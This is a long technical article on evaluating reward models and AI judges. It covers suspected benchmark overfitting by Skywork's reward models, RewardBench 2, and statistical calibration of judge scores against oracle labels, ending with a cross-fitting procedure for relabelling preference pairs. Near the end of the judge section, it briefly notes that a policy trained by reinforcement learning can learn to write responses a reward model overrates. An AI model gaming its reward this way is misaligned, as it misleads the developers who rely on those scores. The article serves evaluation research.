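In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) thought the results were too good to be true. Wang had led the work on HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in Skywork's first mixture. Scores on some of the seven benchmarks barely correlate across models, yet the flagship had made large gains on all of them. Skywork had not released the training data, so nobody outside the team could check it for benchmark items.

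Wang found an indirect test in JudgeBench, where a model has to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to difficult questions. Its knowledge section has 154 items, adapted from the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times, such as KKKKK. The instruction has no bearing on which answer is correct, and the responses also give the letter elsewhere. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, then scored five Skywork models again.

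| Model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Llama 8B, 40M version | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2 Llama 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2 Qwen 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B, v0.1 | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B, v0.2 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

A drop of about 5 points seems to be the normal effect of the edit. The v0.1 model dropped 5.5 points, and it is unlikely to have learned the template from JudgeBench because it came out about a month earlier. The flagship therefore dropped about 8 points more than the other models, or 12 or 13 items.

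With 154 items, that is suggestive evidence. The flagship lost 9 points more than the ordinary V2 Llama model. The standard error of that difference is probably around 4 points, although it depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction, which Wang doesn't report. After the edit, the flagship got only five fewer items right than the ordinary version.

Even if the excess is real, it could have several causes. The flagship's training data might have included JudgeBench items, or other questions with the same closing instruction. The flagship might also have scored responses partly on whether they followed that instruction, which would have helped if incorrect answers broke it more often. That last explanation doesn't fit well, because the ordinary V2 Llama model is nearly as good at checking precise instructions (66.2% against 67.8% on RewardBench 2) and lost only 4.6 points.

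Wang called the test imperfect and wrote that the flagship "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. Wang added that overfitting to JudgeBench's template would not imply overfitting to MMLU-Pro, whose prompts lack the instruction. Without the training data, Wang could not tell whether the cause was leaked items, data chosen to suit the benchmarks, or something Llama had learned before Skywork trained it. Wang raised the last possibility because the Llama model averaged about 6 points more than a newer Qwen model of the same size trained on the same preference data.

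### Skywork's checks and an outside test

Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. A later version of their paper describes a stricter check, which looked for shared runs of five or more words in the prompts and both responses. A language model then reviewed the matches, and none of the new ones was real contamination. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against Wang's suggestion that someone could paraphrase a question or reorder its answer choices, since the check might not flag a thorough paraphrase for review.

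Skywork doesn't appear to have replied publicly to Wang's JudgeBench test. The later version of the paper does add evidence that the reward models help to train better policies, which Wang had noted was missing. A Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained with the ordinary V2 Llama model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained with the older 27B model. The ordinary V2 model also agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs in a private test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues didn't include the flagship in either experiment.

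The best evidence for the flagship comes from RewardBench 2, which had not been released when the team was tracking the other six benchmarks. The flagship scored 86.5 on it and the ordinary version 84.1, a gap similar to those on several older benchmarks. The extra training data therefore seems to have helped with more than JudgeBench's template. However, RewardBench 2 had been public for about a month when the models came out, so it was not a fully held-out test.

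In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result for the ordinary version. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to avoid contamination, collected responses from 20 language models, and compared ten reward models two at a time. For each of the 45 matchups, they kept the ten response pairs on which the two reward models differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. Skywork's original 27B model came first, agreeing with Claude 91.6% of the time, and the V2 Llama model came last at 24.9%.

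In most of the selected pairs the two reward models prefer different responses, so when one is right the other is wrong, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. The 24.9% therefore isn't an ordinary accuracy. The selection also depends on how Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores, which was by its highest and lowest score. A single extreme score can make all of a model's other gaps look small, and that model is then compared with the others mainly on pairs where their gaps are large. The result gives reason to doubt that the V2 model is better everywhere, but it doesn't show that its benchmark scores came from overfitting.

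### RewardBench 2 and its lower scores

The Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had also led the first benchmark, released *RewardBench 2* in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The researchers also checked for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on the first benchmark. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than they had on the first benchmark.

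The new format lowers scores by itself, so those 20 points don't measure how much selection had inflated the old scores. Suppose a model prefers the correct response in 93% of pairs, and each prompt gains two more incorrect responses that are just as hard to reject. If the three comparisons were independent, the model would get all of them right $0.93^3$, or 80%, of the time. But all three use the same score for the correct response, so they are not independent. With normally distributed scores the figure is about 84%, so the format alone would lower the model's score by about 9 points.

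Harder tasks account for much of the rest. One new category tests whether responses follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u, and Skywork's original 27B model got only 40.3% of these right. The model scored 75.8 overall but averaged 82.8 on the other five categories, close to what the change of format would predict. The drop can therefore be explained without inflation, but the categories differ in other ways too, so this doesn't rule inflation out.

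General-purpose language models are a useful comparison, since their developers presumably weren't trying to top RewardBench. GPT-4o fell 21.8 points, from 86.7 on the first benchmark to 64.9 on the second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 19.5, from 84.2 to 64.7. Skywork's original models fell less, by 18.0 and 19.4 points. If selection had greatly inflated Skywork's old scores, its models should have fallen further than the others.

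RewardBench 2 reports possible signs of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated less closely for other teams' reward models than for those trained for the paper. Selection on the first benchmark would produce this pattern. It could also occur if the other teams' models were closer together in quality, because the correlation would then depend more on noise.

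RewardBench 2 uses fresh prompts, but its scores are still an incomplete guide to choosing a reward model. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. In reinforcement learning, the match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Some high-scoring reward models did little to improve a policy built from a different base model, so RewardBench 2 recommends copying a top model's training recipe instead of simply downloading the model.

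### The benchmarks in late 2026

By 2026, scores on the first RewardBench were so high that it could barely distinguish between good reward models. In June, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, an unofficial tracker, still listed the V2 flagship's 97.8 as the benchmark's highest overall score, almost a year after the model's release. The page's top scores on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench were 92.1 and 93.3. As recently as March, Fein and colleagues had reported that the ordinary V2 Llama model led RewardBench 2.

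Researchers also continue to use Skywork's earlier work. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (May 2026) notes that the 8B model trained on v0.2 was the most downloaded of the dedicated reward models it tested. In September, *Patterning in Practice* used the v0.2 pairs to train the reward model it set out to debias. The V2 models depend on those pairs too, because Skywork's annotators started from the v0.2 dataset to build the new one.

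## Correcting an AI judge with a small set of trusted labels

Benchmarks such as RewardBench come with trusted labels, but a developer who wants to know how well a chatbot answers its own users has to pay for such labels. Developers often have a cheap AI model, called a judge, score the answers instead. Landesberg and Narayan propose having the judge score every response and a more trusted source label a small random sample, called the oracle slice. The developer uses the slice to fit a curve that converts judge scores into expected oracle labels, then uses the slice again to estimate the curve's remaining error. If the second step checks the curve against the same labels used to fit it, the estimated average error is zero, however wrong the curve is on other responses.

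### The judge and the oracle

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five policies answered each prompt: Llama 3.3 70B (the base policy), the same model with another random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the 70B model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the oracle. Both followed the same instructions to rate each response from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1.

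GPT-5 scored all of the roughly 25,000 responses, so the researchers could hide most of its scores and compare each estimate with the full average. Because the oracle was an AI model, the experiment shows only how well the method predicts GPT-5's scores. If GPT-5 and the judge both overrate long answers, the method can't detect that bias.

### A curve that never decreases

Isotonic regression finds the curve with the lowest squared error among all curves that never go down as the judge's score goes up. The algorithm sorts the responses by judge score. Wherever a label is lower than the one before it, it replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the sequence no longer decreases.

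The table shows a made-up slice of five responses. The second and third labels are out of order, so both get a fitted value of 0.6. For each row, the last two columns use a curve refitted without that row's response, with straight lines between neighbouring fitted values and flat ends.

| Judge score | Oracle label | Fitted value | Residual | Fitted without this response | Out-of-fold residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
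| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version that also uses the response's length. The first stage predicts the oracle label from the judge score and the length with a smooth, flexible regression. The second stage ranks the responses by that prediction and fits an isotonic curve to the ranks. Two responses with the same judge score can then get different calibrated scores if their lengths differ. In the experiment, adding length raised the share of policy pairs that the method ordered correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%, but it also slightly increased the typical error in each policy's estimated average, from 0.022 to 0.026.

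### Estimating the error that remains

The corrected estimate of a policy's average oracle label is

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{average of } \hat f(s)}_{\text{all responses}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } y - \hat f_{-k}(s)}_{\text{oracle slice}}.$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for a response and $y$ is the response's oracle label. The curve $\hat f$ is fit to the whole slice, and $\hat f_{-k}$ is fit without fold $k$, which contains the response. If the calibrated scores average 0.74 over all responses and the out-of-fold residuals average +0.02, the estimate is 0.76.

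With in-sample residuals, the second term would always be zero. Isotonic regression replaces labels with their averages, so the fitted values have the same mean as the labels, as in the table. Individual residuals can be large and still cancel, whereas the memorising model in the earlier cross-fitting example had a correction of zero because every residual was zero. Least-squares and logistic regression with a constant term also give fitted values with the same mean as the labels, so this problem affects many common calibration methods.

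In-sample residuals are also too small. Their typical size in the table is 0.06, compared with 0.22 for out-of-fold residuals, so an interval based on in-sample residuals would be far too narrow.

### How much of the damage comes from reuse

A confidence interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Intervals based on raw judge scores had 0% coverage because the raw averages were typically off by 0.083, while the sampling noise with 1,000 prompts was only about 0.005.

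Calibration removed most of the error, but intervals that treated the fitted curve as exact covered the true value only 15–52% of the time. A jackknife raised this coverage to 70–89%. It refits the curve repeatedly, leaving out one fold of the slice each time, and widens the interval to account for the variation in the resulting estimates. Coverage reached about 95% when Landesberg and Narayan combined the corrected estimate with a bootstrap, which resampled the prompts with replacement 2,000 times and refit the curve each time.

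The last step changed both the estimate and the interval, so it doesn't show how much each change helped, but an appendix gives enough detail for a rough answer. For each experiment, the researchers divided the estimate's error by its reported standard error. The average of this ratio shows whether the estimates were too high or too low, and its standard deviation should be 1 if the intervals have the right width.

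| Share of responses with oracle labels | Method | Coverage | Average ratio | Standard deviation of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Curve treated as exact | 22% | +1.52 | 9.01 |
| 5% | Jackknife | 80% | +0.48 | 3.11 |
| 5% | Corrected estimate and bootstrap | 95% | +0.10 | 0.98 |
| 50% | Curve treated as exact | 56% | −0.07 | 2.63 |
| 50% | Jackknife | 87% | −0.05 | 1.96 |
| 50% | Corrected estimate and bootstrap | 97% | +0.11 | 0.92 |

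The jackknife rows use the uncorrected estimate, which is also what in-sample residuals would produce, because their correction is zero. With 5% of responses labelled, this estimate was too high by 0.48 standard errors on average. That shift alone would lower coverage to about 92%, so it explains roughly 3 of the 15 missing percentage points. With 50% labelled, the average shift was almost zero, but coverage was still 8 points short. Most of the shortfall therefore came from underestimating the uncertainty in the curve. However, the averages combine three policies, so if one was overrated and another underrated, those biases would cancel in the average and widen the spread instead.

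Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested more directly what happens when the same labels are used for training and correction. They estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite data and a few hundred labels from field visits. They trained boosted trees on the labels and corrected the predictions with out-of-fold residuals. When they instead trained one model on all the labels and used its in-sample residuals, coverage fell moderately below the 90% target, though the shortfall faded as the number of labels rose from 319 to 957. Coverage fell much further when they left out the correction.

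Coverage in the Arena experiment reached 99% in some settings, possibly because of another kind of reuse. Each policy's true value was its average GPT-5 score on the same benchmark that supplied the oracle slice. Noise in the slice's labels could therefore push the estimate and the "true" value in the same direction, making the estimate look more accurate than it would for new prompts.

### The unhelpful policy and the transport audit

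The corrected estimate is reliable only if judge scores relate to oracle labels in the same way for the policy being evaluated as for the policy that supplied the labeled slice. Landesberg and Narayan test this with a check they call a transport audit. They collect oracle labels for some of the evaluated policy's responses, subtract the calibrated scores from those labels, and test whether the average difference is zero. They suggest 50 to 200 labels per policy.

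The curve fitted to the base policy passed for three of the other policies and failed for the unhelpful one, which it overrated by 0.31 on average. Cross-fitting cannot detect distribution shift, so it could not have found this error. The unhelpful policy's corrected score is reported as about 0.48, against about 0.75 for the others. If that were right, its uncorrected score would have been 0.79, the highest of the five, and at least four of the ten pairwise comparisons would have been wrong. Since the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly, 0.48 is probably the uncorrected score, which would put the true average at about 0.17. The error left the ranking intact only because the policy was so much worse than the others.

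The audit labels must be separate from the labels used to fit the curve. On the slice used for fitting, the residuals average zero by construction, so the audit would always pass. A developer who refits the curve after a failed audit therefore needs new labels, or out-of-fold residuals, to test the new curve.

Passing the audit doesn't rule out a small bias. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 200 labels and a significance threshold adjusted for four policies, the audit would detect a bias of 0.05 about 85% of the time, but a bias of 0.02 only about 14% of the time. A difference of 0.02 between two policies may well matter to a developer.

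Landesberg and Narayan repeated the experiment with short programming problems, using unit tests as the oracle and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Two policies failed the audit. The calibrated judge overrated programs written by GPT-4o mini itself by 0.065, and deliberately faulty ones by 0.28. Nearly a third of the faulty programs had judge scores below the base policy's 10th percentile, where there were few labels for fitting the curve.

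The researchers then excluded both policies when they calculated that calibration had reduced the typical error by 18% with 49 labels and 60% with 244. They also excluded the unhelpful policy from the coverage figures for the Arena experiment. These exclusions are reasonable if developers run the audit and reject estimates that fail it, but the results are too optimistic for a developer who skips the audit.

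The audits also add to the cost. Landesberg and Narayan report that the method was 14 times cheaper than having GPT-5 score everything, at $4.05 against $55, with oracle labels for 5% of the base policy's responses. The $4.05 excludes the audits. At the same price per label, auditing the other four policies with 200 labels each would add about $1.76, making the method about 9.5 times cheaper instead of 14.

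Five percent may also be too few labels. With 50 labels for 1,000 responses, uncertainty about the curve made up about 90% of the variance. To get the most precision from a budget, they show, the ratio of oracle labels to judge scores should be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a judge score}}{\text{cost of an oracle label}} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}$ measure how much noise one label contributes to the curve and one response contributes to the average. With their estimates of 0.064 for the cost ratio and 0.45 for the variance ratio, the best share was about 17%.

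### Prediction-powered inference and other corrections

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also adds an average residual to an average prediction. It assumes that the model was trained on data other than the labels used to compute the residuals. An off-the-shelf judge such as GPT-4.1 nano meets this condition if it has never seen the oracle labels, so a developer could apply the method to its raw scores without folds. Landesberg and Narayan's method reuses the labels only because it fits a curve to them. If the curve predicts the oracle better than the raw scores do, the residuals are smaller and the interval is narrower.

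A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it as

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}}),$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the average trusted label and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's average verdicts on the test responses and the labelled ones. At $\lambda = 0$ the judge has no influence, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the original method. Developers choose $\lambda$ with the same labels, which does little harm for a single parameter, as with the temperature.

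Zrnic and Candès extended prediction-powered inference to models trained on the trusted labels themselves. They train one model per fold, leaving that fold out, and average the models' predictions over the unlabelled data. The same models are used for the predictions and the residuals, so on average the models' errors cancel exactly. Landesberg and Narayan use the full-slice curve for the predictions and the fold curves for the residuals, so the errors cancel only approximately. Their curve is stable, so the difference should be small.

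Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the labels differently, for judges that mark each response correct or incorrect. They estimate the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct responses it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of incorrect ones it rejects. If the judge accepts a share $\hat p$ of all responses, the corrected accuracy is

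$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60% of responses, the estimated share of correct responses is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. This correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, remains valid if the labelled set has a different share of correct responses from the test set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

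Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage. On pairs of Arena responses, they changed the share of labelled pairs in which the first response won from its natural 51% to 30% or 70%. Their method was then off by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed within 0.007 on average. When the labelled pairs kept the natural share, their method did better, with a typical error of 0.009 against 0.032. They also report a larger advantage for their method in another comparison on 9,999 pairs, 0.004 against 0.061. The 0.004 can't be the full error for Arena users in general, because even the average of all 9,999 human labels has a standard error of 0.005.

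*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Having labels for a random sample of the responses under evaluation favours prediction-powered inference or a fitted curve, while having only an older labelled set with a different mix of good and bad responses favours Lee and colleagues' correction.

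Reusing one correction for several policies is risky with any of these methods. Suppose two models are each right 50% of the time, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 for the first model. For the second, its specificity is the same but its sensitivity is 0.7. If the developer corrects both scores using the first model's rates, the second model will appear to be 42% accurate. If a weaker judge has rates of 0.65 for the first model, and only its sensitivity changes for the second, to 0.55, the estimate falls to 33%. The judge's sensitivity differs by 10 points in both cases, but the correction divides the resulting error by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0.6 for the better judge and 0.3 for the weaker one.

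Fiedler found such differences in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for the judge Mistral Large was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the case study, sharing the correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

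### Calibrating a panel of judges

Trusted labels can also help combine several judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared keeping only the most accurate judges with keeping all of them and calibrating their combined verdict. Li used half of the labels to rank the judges, weight them and fit the calibration, and the other half only for evaluation, repeating this over 100 random splits. On RewardBench 2, with 174 reward models as judges, the full panel had a log loss of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the best five.

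A weak judge can help if its mistakes follow a pattern. If the calibration labels show that a judge is right only 30% of the time, reversing its verdicts makes it right 70% of the time.

The losses are so low that they need checking. Li capped probabilities at 99.9%, so one fully confident mistake among the roughly 930 evaluation pairs would add 0.007 to the log loss, more than the full panel's total. Yet the best single reward models get several percent of RewardBench 2 wrong. The panel may be that much better than its members, but if the correct response always came first in the data, the calibration could learn to favour the first position, and the loss would be just as low. Li randomised the order for judges added to the benchmarks' original panels, but the RewardBench 2 panel had no added judges. Swapping the two responses in half of the pairs would test this explanation. Splitting the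 data can't test it because both halves would have the same pattern.

### When the judge is a reward model trained on the oracle labels

Cross-fitting the curve is enough for Landesberg and Narayan because the judge's scores don't depend on the slice's labels. If the judge is a reward model trained on those labels, leaving a response out when fitting the curve doesn't remove its label's influence on its score. In the earlier example of a model that memorised an expert's labels, every fold's curve would map scores of 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. All the out-of-fold residuals would be zero, and the estimate would still be 0.70 instead of 0.60.

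The developer therefore has to leave each fold out of the reward model's training as well. With five folds, this could work as follows:

1. Train a reward model on three folds.
2. Fit the curve on the fourth fold.
3. Calculate the residuals on the fifth.
4. Rotate the folds until each has supplied residuals once, then average the five calibrated models' predictions over all the responses and add the average residual.

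Fitting the curve on a separate fold keeps the interval narrower. A curve fitted to the reward model's scores on the responses it was trained on would be too steep for new responses, which would make the residuals larger. This wouldn't bias the estimate, since the residuals would correct for the badly fitted curve.

Five training runs may be practical, but repeating them for each of 2,000 bootstrap samples would take 10,000 runs. Zrnic and Candès used only 30 bootstrap models in their simulations. They also applied their method to a neural network for images, fine-tuning all its layers in three folds to estimate the share of spiral galaxies. With 10,000 labels, the ends of the confidence intervals varied by about 0.003 between repetitions, and by nearly 0.004 when they used a tenth of the labels for training and the rest for the correction.

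For most reward models, it is simpler to keep the oracle labels out of training, as with the pairs set aside to fit a temperature. The reward model is then a fixed judge, and the developer can cross-fit only the curve. Cross-fitting the whole reward model makes more sense if the oracle labels are a large part of its training data.

Neither approach ensures that the curve will be accurate for a policy that uses the reward model. Best-of-N sampling is the easier case, because it picks responses by their scores. If nothing else distinguishes the winners, the curve already accounts for lucky high scores. But the winners may score above the labelled range, where the isotonic curve is flat. If the developer has labelled 50 random responses, the best of another 64 will score higher than all of them 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning is harder to correct for, because the policy can learn to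 write responses that the reward model overrates, so the same score corresponds to lower quality. The developer can measure this change only with oracle labels on the trained policy's own responses.

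## A procedure for keeping training, correction and evaluation apart

If a judge was trained on the oracle labels, the developer has to leave each fold out of both the judge's training and the fitting of the curve. For other corrections too, a pair can fairly test a step only if the pair's label did not influence that step or anything before it. The procedure below applies this rule to a whole project. It is a proposal that combines methods from the earlier cases, and none of those studies used all of it.

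In the example, a developer has 20,000 preference pairs from about 8,000 prompts and suspects that many labels are wrong. The developer wants to know whether flipping the most doubtful labels produces a better reward model.

### The steps on 20,000 pairs

1. List every use of every pair. The list should include uses from before the project, such as a public reward model that someone trained on the same pairs, and decisions that people made after seeing earlier results. Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Gluttony*, describe an indirect form of data peeking, in which one researcher publishes a finding and another uses it to choose a hypothesis, then tests that hypothesis on the same dataset.
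2. Group pairs that have the same prompt or nearly identical prompts, and never divide a group.
3. Seal 4,000 pairs, chosen at random by group. Nobody scores or relabels them until the last step.
4. Divide the other 16,000 pairs into five folds of about 3,200. Train five reward models, each on four folds (12,800 pairs), and use each one to score the fold it didn't train on.
5. Apply a relabelling rule chosen in advance to these out-of-fold scores. Here the rule flips the 5% of pairs in each fold with the lowest score gaps, or 800 pairs in all.
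6. Train a final model on all 16,000 pairs with the new labels, and another on the same pairs with the original labels.
7. Compare the two final models on the sealed set once, using its original labels or new human ones.

This takes seven training runs. Five of them use only 80% of the training pairs, so the total computation is about six times that of training one model on all 16,000.

If a model is right on 72% of the 4,000 sealed pairs, its accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/4000}$, or 0.7 percentage points. The estimated difference between the two models is more precise, because they make many of the same mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 400 sealed pairs, and the relabelled model is right on 240 of those and the original on 160. The gain is 80 pairs, or 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. Results on pairs from the same prompt tend to be correlated.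 With an average of 2.5 pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise to nearly 0.6 points.

These figures account for random variation in which pairs are in the sealed set, but not for random variation in training. In the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models that differed only in their random seeds had accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Two such models would typically differ by about 1.1 points even without any correction. The 2-point gain is therefore good evidence that this relabelled model is better than this original one, but weaker evidence that relabelling helps. Training each version with three seeds would better test whether it does, and would bring the total to 11 runs.

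If the labels in the sealed set share the models' bias, they can't show whether the flipped labels were wrong, so the developer also needs an audit sample of flipped pairs with new human labels.

### Keeping related pairs together

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, illustrate the effect of grouping with a constructed example of 30 people, each with 20 segments of brain recording. A random split of the segments gives an accuracy of 97.0%, because the classifier was trained on other segments from the same people. Holding out whole people gives 71.0%. Repeating the random split many times would make the inflated estimate look more stable without correcting it. Grouping adds no training runs, since the number of folds stays the same.

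For preference pairs, a developer could link any two prompts that share 13 consecutive words, the overlap length Skywork's team searched for, and treat all prompts connected by a chain of links as one group. Common openings can link thousands of otherwise unrelated prompts, so the developer should check the size of the largest group before making the folds.

Grouping by prompt estimates how the reward model will do on new prompts from familiar annotators. Testing it on new annotators as well means discarding many pairs. If the developer seals 20% of prompts and 20% of annotators, and annotators labelled prompts at random, only 4% of pairs (800) have both a sealed prompt and a sealed annotator. Another 32% (6,400) have one but not the other, and the developer has to discard them. That leaves 12,800 pairs for training. A developer who can't spare those pairs could group by prompt and collect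 a few hundred pairs from new annotators.

### Cheaper versions

Five extra training runs are often unnecessary. The right shortcut depends on how many choices the correction involves and which parts of the reward model were trained on the pairs.

| Version | Extra training | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| One held-out slice of 1,000 pairs | None | The correction has one or two parameters |
| Last layer refitted in each fold | Five small regressions | The language model underneath never trained on these pairs, and rough scores will do |
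| Adapter trained in each fold | Five lighter runs | The language model underneath never trained on these pairs, but a last layer alone is too inaccurate |
| Whole model trained in each fold | Five full runs | The correction needs a score for every pair, close to what the final model would give |

A slice of 1,000 pairs is enough to estimate an average confidence of 70% to within about 1.5 points, and a calibrator with two parameters would have an optimism of only about 0.002 in log loss. *Probability calibration*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends a two-parameter curve for small samples and states that isotonic regression does as well or better with more than about 1,000 samples. Platt's intercept is of little use for preference pairs because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. A weight on the difference in length would be a more useful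 second parameter.

Refitting the last layer takes little compute because the developer can store the language model's representation of each response and reuse it in every fold. An adapter, a small set of added weights, can change the representation, so the developer has to run the responses through the network again for each fold. Baygin and colleagues allow reuse of a representation only if it wasn't fitted to the current labels, so the developer can't reuse stored representations from a reward model already fine-tuned in full on the 16,000 pairs.

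If the last layer is an ordinary least-squares regression, one fit on all the data provides every leave-one-out error. The error for pair $i$ from a model fitted without it is

$$e_{(-i)} = \frac{e_i}{1-h_{ii}},$$

where $e_i$ is the error in the full fit and $h_{ii}$, the leverage, measures how strongly pair $i$ pulls its own prediction. With 4,096 weights and 16,000 pairs, the average leverage is 0.26, so a typical out-of-fold error is about a third larger than the in-sample one. This formula leaves out single pairs, not groups, so it is unsuitable when many pairs share a prompt.

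### When fold models differ from the final model

The five fold models can score on different scales, so some models' gaps are larger than others'. Suppose one model's gaps average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 1, and another model's gaps are 1.5 times as large. Both models are right on 73% of pairs, but a rule that flips every pair with a gap below −1 would flip 5.5% of the first model's pairs and 10.3% of the second's. The example avoids this by flipping a fixed share of each fold.

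For medical classifiers, *Beyond validation loss* (2026) instead maps each fold's scores to a common median and spread, using the scores of healthy controls as the reference. A developer can do something similar for a reward model by dividing each fold's gaps by their standard deviation. The mapping has little effect on scores already bunched near 0 and 1, so the developer should apply it to raw gaps rather than probabilities.

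For the same reason, a calibrator fitted to the fold models' scores may not suit the final model. By default, scikit-learn keeps all five fold models, gives each its own calibrator, and averages their probabilities. Every calibrator then matches its model, but scoring a response takes five times the computation. Scikit-learn can also fit one calibrator to all the out-of-fold scores and attach it to a model trained on everything. This takes less computation but assumes that the final model's scores are on the same scale as the fold models'. Theoretical support for such shortcuts is limited. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a guarantee for cross-fitted calibration error, but notes that the guarantee doesn't cover a single curve made by combining the curves from separate folds. If the developer has 1,000 pairs to spare, they can avoid the problem by fitting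 the temperature to the final model's scores on those pairs.

Splitting also leaves less data for training. The fold models in the example train on 64% of the 20,000 pairs and the final models on 80%. Using ten folds would raise the fold models' share to 72% but require five more runs. At the end, the developer can train a model for release on all 20,000 pairs, including the sealed ones. None of the fold models trained on the sealed pairs, so the average of their scores can be used to relabel those pairs. Baygin and colleagues point out that such a refit gives no new performance estimate, so the result to report is still the earlier one from the sealed pairs.

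### More than one correction

Suppose the developer also wants a temperature for the relabelled model. The out-of-fold scores from step 4 won't do, because they come from models trained on the original labels. The relabelled model's scores on its own training pairs won't do either. One solution is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole relabelling procedure inside each outer fold's training data:

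1. Set one of the five folds aside.
2. Among the other four folds, train four models, each without one of those folds, and use them to relabel the pairs they didn't train on.
3. Train a model on the four relabelled folds and use it to score the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five folds, then fit the temperature to all the scores.

This adds $5 \times (4+1) = 25$ runs. Ten of them are avoidable, because the same model trained without folds 1 and 2 can score fold 2 when fold 1 is set aside and fold 1 when fold 2 is set aside. It is more sensible to use the folds for relabelling and fit the temperature on a held-out slice, which needs no extra runs.

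The number of runs rises quickly if the developer also chooses among settings. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $C$ candidate combinations of settings, it is $K_o(K_i C + 1)$. Baygin and colleagues calculate that a full search over five settings with four values each, using ten outer and five inner folds, would take 51,210 runs, while trying 100 random combinations would take 5,010. They consider nesting unnecessary when every choice is fixed in advance, or when a large test set stays untouched until the end. The sealed set therefore removes the need for nesting in the final evaluation, but not in fitting a later correction.

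Two small corrections can also interfere with each other. *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) adds a local adjustment to an existing calibrator and warns that fitting both to the same calibration set overfits that set. Its remedy is to fit the calibrator on all folds but one, then fit the adjustment using the calibrator's output on the remaining fold.

*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that a calibrator fitted to pooled out-of-fold scores still uses every label. Refitting it without fold 5 doesn't make fold 5 a strict test set, because the scores for folds 1 to 4 still come from models that trained on fold 5. This leakage should hardly matter if the calibrator is a single temperature, but it could if the calibrator is a flexible curve.

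### Reusing a test set safely

A project usually produces many versions, so a sealed set that permits only one comparison is frustrating. Two methods from 2015 make the set reusable by limiting how much each result reveals about the test labels.

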